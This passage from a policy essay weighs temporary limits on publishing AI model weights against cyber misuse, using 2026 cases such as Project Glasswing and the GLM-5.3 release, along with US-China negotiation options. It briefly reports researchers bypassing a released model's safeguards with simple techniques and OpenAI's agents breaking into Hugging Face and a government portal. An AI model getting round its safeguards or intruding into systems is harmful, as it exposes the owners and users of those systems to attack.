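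Catastrophes need separate treatment because even a very small chance of one can outweigh everything else. Suppose that public weights add a one-in-10,000 chance each month of an attack that causes $1 trillion of damage. That adds $100 million a month to h, and the four-month delay is now worth $360 million instead of losing $40 million. If the monthly chance is one in a million, the delay still loses $36 million. The delay breaks even at a monthly chance of one in 100,000, and no evidence available to a government could reliably show whether the actual chance is above or below that.

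The model may also overstate how much a delay reduces the risk of catastrophe, since some of the harm it counts as avoided is only postponed. Suppose a country needs 24 months to prepare for a new kind of attack, and each month that the weights are available before it is ready carries the one-in-10,000 risk. If it starts preparing today and the weights appear today, the chance of a catastrophe before it is ready is about 0.24%. A four-month delay shortens the exposed period to 20 months and lowers the chance to about 0.20%, and a twelve-month delay lowers it to about 0.12%. But if the country starts preparing only when the weights appear, it is exposed for 24 months however long the delay, so the delay postpones the risk without reducing it.

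### Adaptation buffers

The best argument for a temporary delay is that it gives people time to prepare for a capability they know is coming. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner calls this time an "adaptation buffer", which lasts from when the first frontier model has a capability until everyone has access to it.

Toner does not think governments can keep a fixed capability out of public hands indefinitely, because the cost of reproducing it falls every year. She compares this to controlling nuclear weapons in a world where a bomb needs less and less uranium, until inspectors have to watch anyone with a large plot of land. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* points out that nuclear controls have required an inspection agency, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation, even though enriched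 uranium is a physical bottleneck. Delaying the spread of a capability by several months needs much less enforcement.

In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) make a similar case for reducing the damage a capability does once it has spread. They divide the measures into avoidance, defence and remedy. For an attack on a hospital's computers, avoidance might mean policing that deters attackers, defence would mean fixing the flaw the attacker needs, and remedy would mean backups that let the hospital reopen the next day. None of these measures depends on which country the attacker's model came from, so they remain useful after the delay ends.

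Screening DNA orders also helps whether the user has Chinese or American weights. Someone who wants to build a dangerous virus with a model's help may still need to order DNA from a company that makes it. The company can compare the requested sequence with those of known pathogens and check who the customer is. A government could use the delay to make all its suppliers do this. Holdout countries can weaken screening too, though, because a customer refused in one country may find a supplier abroad that doesn't check.

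Toner also suggests stockpiling protective equipment, building vaccine capacity, training critical infrastructure operators and planning for recovery after a major cyberattack. She describes this list as a non-specialist's sketch. Most of these measures would take years, so a four-month delay could let a government start them but finish few, if any.

Toner describes two ways to lengthen a buffer. One is to delay the capability's wide availability. The other is to forecast it further in advance, for example by testing how much current models help amateurs with dangerous biology. Forecasting has a clear advantage for a state acting alone, because a foreign release cannot undo the extra months of warning.

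Toner accepts that this strategy might fail. The buffer might be too short, or somebody might discover a technique that suddenly makes models that are already public much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer.

### What did defenders do with early access in 2026?

Anthropic's handling of Mythos Preview is the nearest thing to a test of whether defenders use a lead. On 7 April 2026 the company announced that the model could build sophisticated cyberattacks without human help. It gave access only to selected organisations, through Project Glasswing, so they could find and fix flaws in their own software. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 in August. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) treat this in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* as the arrival of a comparable model without meaningful safeguards. They work at Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but Lambert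 also thinks GLM-5.3 crossed the threshold. The lead lasted just under five months. No law created it, but a ban on publishing weights would have given defenders the same kind of opportunity.

Partners found flaws quickly. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that about 50 of them had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by 22 May. Companies that could repair their own code also fixed many. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found with an older model in an earlier version. Customers of an Anthropic scanning tool that used a weaker model patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

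Progress was much slower in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic's public count for these projects, as Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, recorded it in May and as Anthropic (2026) gave it in November, shows how far the work had got:

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
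| Projects affected | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws patched | 6% | 12% |

By then, Anthropic's models had flagged 37,966 possible software flaws, most of which nobody had checked or reported. The company calls human review the limiting step. Some maintainers had asked it to send reports more slowly because they needed time to design patches. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average.

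VulnCheck, a security company, reached a harsher verdict in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). It found only 217 fixes in Anthropic's detailed public ledger, 15 more than in September. It had also identified 442 officially numbered flaws credited to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited only two of them. Anthropic's two counts of fixes are hard to reconcile, but both are small next to the number of findings. The low number of exploited flaws is weaker evidence of failure, since the programme was meant to fix flaws before anyone exploited them.

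Reviewing the reports took up volunteers' time. According to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026), Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, received 45 reports through Glasswing and had analysed 34 by early November. Of these, 19 were not vulnerabilities, and he had confirmed six as minor.

Funding for repairs came late, four and a half months into the lead and after Z.ai had announced GLM-5.3. Anthropic announced a $35 million fund for open-source security in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), published on 21 August. According to The Next Web (2026), the fund consists of credits and will pay for patching, automating scans and repairs, and designs that rule out whole classes of attack.

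OpenAI later showed that a developer can prepare repairs as well as find flaws. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) relays a TechCrunch report that the company scanned the core of the Linux operating system and prepared patches for 948 potential issues for $1.2 million, or about $1,300 each. If that result is typical, a lack of money need not prevent the next lead from being used much faster.

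A published patch doesn't protect anyone who hasn't installed it. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) calls the time between a patch's publication and its installation the "patch gap", and GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox, described earlier, exploited it. Infosecurity Magazine reported a finding by Moody's that exploited flaws typically take three months to patch. If writing a fix takes two weeks and installing it takes another three months, the whole process would take up about three and a half months of a four-month delay.

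The PHP flaws of October were a smaller test of the same problem. A large majority of websites run PHP, and several teams using AI had found two critical flaws in it. OpenAI led the team that wrote the fixes, and the plan was to release them before attackers knew what to look for. But *The Hackening* (Zvi, 2026) reports that the secret came out more than six hours early, and that Amazon had seen attackers exploiting the flaws four days before the official disclosure. One security company had rediscovered them with a frontier model and a prompt that asked only for bad vulnerabilities in PHP. *Black October* (Sundararajan) adds that the first patch left out older versions and that volunteers did much of the work. A head start that relies on keeping a flaw secret is therefore likely to get shorter as more people obtain capable models.

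On this evidence, defenders used the five months to make some important software safer, mostly where a company could assign its own engineers to the work. They did much less for software that no company owns. This is consistent with a D(m) that is small at first, though five months is too short to show how it would have grown.

### What does the restricting state lose?

Export controls on weights would deprive some defenders of a tool. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face used the open-weight GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July. Cisco has released open-weight models that search code for flaws. A ban on comparable American weights would make such work more dependent on a developer's permission. TechCrunch reported that some security researchers already felt OpenAI's access rules left them worse off than attackers who use open weights with the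 safeguards removed.

A delay can be used to give vetted defenders access to the closed model before comparable weights appear abroad. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, a 2023 paper, argues that the developers who spend most on computing will keep having the best models, and could use them to counter the weaker ones that have spread. The paper adds that this may fail where attack is much easier than defence. Access also takes time to arrange. In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations to the original 50 or so in Project Glasswing (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026), but the total is still a tiny fraction of those with something to protect. War on the Rocks' *Anthropic's Nuclear Bomb* argues that everyone outside the programme, including governments, was left exposed.

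A ban may push research toward foreign models, because scientists who need to examine or alter a model's weights will use whatever they can download and build their tools for it. The ban would do less harm to research if it covered only models that American developers were going to keep closed anyway. A government could also let researchers study restricted weights in secure facilities, though this would work better for a project on model safety than for a student or a start-up that wants to sell what it builds.

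The holdout also gains users and influence, particularly if other countries begin to doubt American supply. IBM's podcast *Security Intelligence* discussed a report that Mistral was building its own cybersecurity model because Europe lacked access to Mythos. A restriction can therefore both raise k and shorten m. The best defence of a ban on this point is that it can be narrow. Most companies that use open weights for customer service or translation don't need a model that can break into networks, so few of them have a reason to leave if American developers may still publish everything below that level.

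The last objection is that a developer or government may spend its lead keeping secrets instead of preparing anyone. The security expert Bruce Schneier complained in June that Anthropic had released too few details for outsiders to judge its claims and that almost nothing had been patched (Schneier 2026, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*). Keeping an unpatched flaw secret protects the people who use the software, so the industry normally waits 90 days before publishing it. But that reason does not apply to totals, such as the number of unpatched flaws in each kind of software, and without those figures nobody can tell whether a government should extend or end a delay.

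### Length, plan and end date

Planning how to use a delay requires an estimate of how long it will last, and forecasts in 2026 differed widely. In May a Palo Alto Networks executive estimated that organisations had three to five months before AI-driven attacks became normal, according to R&D World's *Defenders have months, not years, to prepare for AI-powered hacking*. In June the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that defenders had only months (Fadilpašić (2026), *'Act now'*). But SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming* quotes a security executive who said that summer that no open-weight model was close to Mythos at building attacks. It also reports that Anthropic expected many rivals to match Mythos within six to 12 months. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in mid-August.

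With the figures in the table, an error of this size changes the sign of the result. A government that expects twelve months and gets five will have begun its longest projects first and finished few of them. It would do better to plan for the shortest plausible delay and start with the most exposed systems.

Much of the plan has to be in place before the delay begins. If defenders in the example had done the three months of preparation in advance, they would have completed $160 million of defences in four months instead of $40 million, and the delay would have gained $80 million instead of losing $40 million. This means deciding beforehand which software matters most, who gets early access to the model and who pays volunteers to check reports and write patches.

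The Cipher Brief's *Anthropic Mythos* (2026) argues that budgets and access to models matter less than how fast an institution can change what it runs, and that many older systems will never get patches. Institutions should plan to disconnect or replace those systems.

An end date limits the cost of a ban that has stopped working. The twelve-month delay in the table gains $120 million if the government lifts the ban when the foreign weights appear. If the government leaves the ban in place for another twelve months, domestic developers lose another $120 million, which cancels the gain. The letters to Anthropic in June contained no end date, so companies could not tell how long the restrictions would last.

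Z.ai, by contrast, announced that it would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for a fixed two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Fasano and colleagues later bypassed the released model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts with simple techniques. Setting a date does not make a delay useful if the developer cannot finish work on the safeguards in that time, or if users can undo that work once they have the weights.

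Deadlines can also slip. In *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, Garrity found in June that ten undisclosed flaws had passed the company's 90-day limit and 168 more would soon reach it, under a policy that allows extensions and exceptions. A law could prevent some delays by ending the ban automatically on a fixed date, or earlier if an independent laboratory finds that published foreign weights have the same capability. Officials who wanted an extension would have to show which defences they had completed and how much longer the rest would take.

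## What could bring a holdout government into a common limit?

A holdout government is most likely to accept a limit on publishing weights if it fears attacks at home more than it values the users and influence that open weights bring. No government is known to have promised another to impose such a limit. The United States and China opened a new dialogue on AI in September 2026, but neither has publicly proposed a limit on publishing weights.

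### Fear of attacks at home

The United States and China both give cyberattacks as a reason for controlling AI exports. BIS justified the January 2025 rule partly by the risk that hostile actors would use advanced models for offensive cyber operations. In October 2026, China's commerce ministry justified its proposed controls on AI that writes and alters malicious code by warning that such technology could threaten national security if "non-state actors or malicious entities" acquired it, according to Global Times.

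The two governments disagree about who the attackers are. The Chinese ministry named no country, while Lutnick named military-intelligence users in China and Russia in his June letter to Anthropic. On 20 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent overstated the role of Chinese models when he said that "any SI-based attack that you see comes from these, the Chinese models" (quoted in Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*). (SI, short for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's term for AI.) OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July and, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, also hacked an Australian government data portal.

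The threat from criminals is the most likely basis for a common limit, because criminals can use AI models to rob banks in Shanghai as well as in Chicago. Neither the Chinese nor the US government would agree to a limit whose stated purpose was to weaken its own intelligence service.

So far, however, fear of attacks has not led either government to restrict open releases. Bessent's response was that American laboratories should stay ahead, and China's draft would license open releases automatically. Fear can also lead a government to build more models. South Korea's science minister, for example, cited cyber threats as a reason for a national frontier programme. A serious attack inside China that used a Chinese open-weight model might change Beijing's position, but no such attack is publicly known.

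### Protecting know-how

China's draft is good evidence that a government will restrict technology to keep its developers' know-how at home, but a limit with this motive differs from one meant to prevent misuse. The commerce ministry promised to remove technologies from the catalogue once they were no longer advanced, according to its statement carried by ITHome. That makes sense for protecting trade secrets. A government worried about misuse would keep a dangerous capability on the list until people had defences against it, however old the technology was.

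According to the same statement, the major economies already had export controls of varying strictness on AI and the other listed technologies, and China was following common international practice. American controls may therefore have made it easier for Beijing to justify its own, although the two governments never negotiated a common rule.

### Chips, money and access

The United States could offer China chips in return for a limit, but the chips now on offer don't seem to be enough. Chinese companies can buy Nvidia's H200 under licence, yet Bessent described a "paucity of orders", which he attributed to China's effort to build its own chip industry (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

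Rented computing power probably gives the United States more leverage. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that China would get nearly a third of its advanced computing power from overseas data centres by the end of 2027, and another 7% from smuggled chips, according to The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*. The American rule of November 2026 restricts such rentals, so Washington could now offer to relax it.

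That offer would partly defeat its own purpose, because Chinese developers would use the computing power to train better models, which they could publish if Beijing later abandoned the limit. The United States would do better to relax the rule in stages, for as long as China kept to the agreement. Bessent seems unlikely to propose this, since he argued that it makes no sense to ban chip sales but allow rentals, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Scott Bessent diz que ataques com base em IA vêm de modelos*.

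Payment has helped bring holdout governments into a treaty before. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited chemicals that destroy the ozone layer and restricted trade in them with non-members. China and India joined only after the members agreed in 1990 to create a fund for developing countries' costs. A treaty on model weights could copy the fund, but trade restrictions would put less pressure on holdouts, since people can download a file without trading with the country that published it.

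Smaller holdouts may care most about access to AI models. France, Switzerland and others support open weights largely because they fear a foreign government will cut off the closed models they use. After the order against Anthropic in June, an American promise of access would not reassure them much. A copy of a closed model's weights on a French government server would reassure France more, because the US government could not switch it off. US law no longer requires a general licence to send the weights, but the developer would have to agree and France would have to keep them secure.

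### Pressure

Pressure has worked on countries that depend on American supplies or protection. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of advanced chipmaking equipment to China, and within a year Japan and the Netherlands, the other main suppliers, had adopted their own controls. Both are American allies, and their manufacturers use American parts. The United States has comparable influence over the United Arab Emirates, which needs American chips for its planned data-centre campus.

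China can retaliate. After the November chip rule, its commerce ministry complained that the United States had broken an understanding between the two presidents and warned of countermeasures. But it extended a pause in its curbs on gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the United States. Zhou Mi, a researcher at the ministry, told The Straits Times that China was "having some patience" but still had "many options".

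Companies could face penalties from both governments. US officials have warned them that China might confiscate their assets under new regulations if they obey American sanctions or export controls, according to Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي*. The US-China trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, so any demand about model weights would compete with demands about tariffs, minerals and chips.

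### Where governments could negotiate

The Wassenaar Arrangement is the main international body for coordinating export controls on conventional arms and technology with military uses. Its 42 members agree on control lists by consensus, and each applies them under its own law. France, Switzerland, South Korea, India and the United States are members, but China and the United Arab Emirates are not. Russia is also a member, and Western governments accuse it of blocking additions to the lists since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

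Wassenaar has no known entry for model weights. Its lists also exempt software and technology "in the public domain", so members would have to change that exemption before they could control open releases. Their experience with hacking tools suggests this could take years. They agreed in 2013 to control "intrusion software", but security researchers objected that the wording covered ordinary defensive work. Members revised the wording in 2017, and the American version took effect only in 2022.

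Allies can avoid a Russian veto by adopting the same controls separately. Several did this for quantum computers and advanced chipmaking technology. In September 2024 BIS added similar controls, with a licence exception that gave countries easier trade if they had matching ones. None of these parallel controls covered weights, and the January 2025 rule did not offer a similar exception to countries that adopted matching controls on weights. An allied agreement could eventually include France and South Korea, but it would leave out the holdout that could publish first.

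China promotes a different body, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Premier Li Qiang proposed in July 2025. The organization has no known plan to restrict model weights, and the export help that Beijing has promised its members might encourage technology to spread. If China wanted a rule on releasing weights, it could use that help to reward members that accept one.

### What have the US-China talks produced?

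The American and Chinese governments discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024. They held the first session of a new AI dialogue during trade talks between 20 and 23 September 2026, led by Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng. They agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to meet again by the end of November, according to China's commerce ministry (2026, *商务部美大司负责人解读第八轮中美经贸磋商成果*). The White House gave the same deadline (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

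Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* listed three topics for the November dialogue between China and the US: how to classify AI risks, which incidents to report and how quickly, and how to involve more countries. Model weights were not on this published agenda. Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that he expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Common tests could help officials decide which weights to hold back, but neither side proposed using them that way.

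Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. The agreement did not appear in any written statement (VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*), and neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it (TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). According to China's account, Xi called for coordination against AI security risks (HotNews.ro's *Mesajul lui Xi după întâlnirea cu Trump*).

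Trump said that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but also that "whoever wins SI wins". According to VOA, he has also said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation".

The two sides had scheduled the next formal session for 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. Neither government appears to have announced a result by the end of the month, and it is unclear whether the session took place. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December.

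### A hypothetical agreement

If the United States and China agreed to forbid publishing weights above a shared training threshold, the obvious choice would be 10<sup>26</sup> operations, which appears in both the January 2025 rule and China's draft. But no known Chinese model has reached that threshold, so China would give up nothing at first. American developers would give up little, because they already keep their largest models closed.

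A threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations would cover the largest Chinese training runs, but it would go out of date quickly. At the rates of improvement assumed earlier, a developer could match a model trained today with 10<sup>25</sup> operations a year later, using a third to a sixth as many. The two governments would have to keep lowering the threshold or replace it with a test of what a model can do.

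**Verification.** Each side could easily see that the other's developers had published a model, but it would be harder to prove that the model was over the threshold. Officials could learn from the published files how many parameters the model uses for each token, but not how much data its developer trained it on. A model with 100 billion active parameters reaches 10<sup>25</sup> operations after training on about 17 trillion tokens. If its developer claimed to have used 15 trillion, foreign officials would need training records to disprove it.

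Governments could test a published model's capabilities, but by then nobody could recall it. To check a model before release, they would have to let foreign inspectors, or a laboratory that both sides trusted, examine it. A government could also blame an anonymous upload on thieves. Even so, a limit on publishing models would need less inspection than a limit on training, because neither side would have to search for secret data centres.

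**A third country.** South Korea's published models probably each took fewer than 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train. With 10,000 H100 chips at the efficiency assumed earlier, a Korean developer could complete a run of that size in 29 days. Matching the models that the Americans and Chinese were withholding might take much longer. By the earlier estimates, a developer with the necessary skills and the same chips would need seven to twelve months to match a capability that takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations today.

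Once Chinese competitors stopped releasing model weights, Korean and French developers would also have more to gain from releasing their own. South Korea would find it easiest to join before its frontier programme produced a model whose users and investors the government would want to protect. The United States and China could offer it access to closed models in return, but they would have to make that offer while South Korea still seemed unimportant to the agreement.

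**The temptation to publish second.** Once one side stops publishing, the other can take its users. Suppose, using invented figures, that public weights do 6 units of harm to each country. A country gains 8 units in business and influence if only its developers publish, and 3 if both countries' developers do. The table gives the American result first.

| | China holds back | China permits release |
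|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 0, 0 | −6, 2 |
| **United States permits release** | 2, −6 | −3, −3 |

Each government does better by permitting release whatever the other does, yet both are worse off than if both had held back. The result changes if publishing alone brings less benefit than the harm it causes at home. If that benefit were 4 instead of 8, a government that broke the agreement would lose 2 overall, so it would hold back as long as it expected the other to do the same.

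The prospect of future models can also discourage cheating. With the original figures, a government that broke the agreement would gain 2 now but lose 3 with every later generation of models, because the other side would stop cooperating. Cheating would benefit it overall only if the chance of each further generation were below 40%. A leader who believes that "whoever wins SI wins" might put the chance that low.

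Quick retaliation would help more. If a generation lasts six months and the other side can publish a comparable model after one month, the cheater's average gain falls from 8 to about 3.8, which is less than the harm of 6. Each government could therefore let its developers keep finished models ready to publish if the other side breaks the agreement.

The temptation to publish weights is stronger in China, where many developers use open weights to win customers, than in the United States, where the leading developers earn money from closed models. Beijing would probably ask for something extra, such as computing power, in return for accepting a limit. Washington might have more trouble keeping its promise. If China adopts its draft rule, officials there could refuse a licence to publish, but American officials have no comparable rule and would face a First Amendment challenge if they wrote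 one.

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution calls an AI arms-control treaty "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", as quoted in The Straits Times. A smaller agreement between China and the United States could require developers to test models and notify both governments a month before publishing weights that crossed an agreed cyber threshold. Abiri (2026), in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, likewise suggests the two governments next discuss what developers must do before release. China could add advance notice to its registration system. The United States could start with voluntary promises from its developers, but would probably need a new law to bind any that refused.
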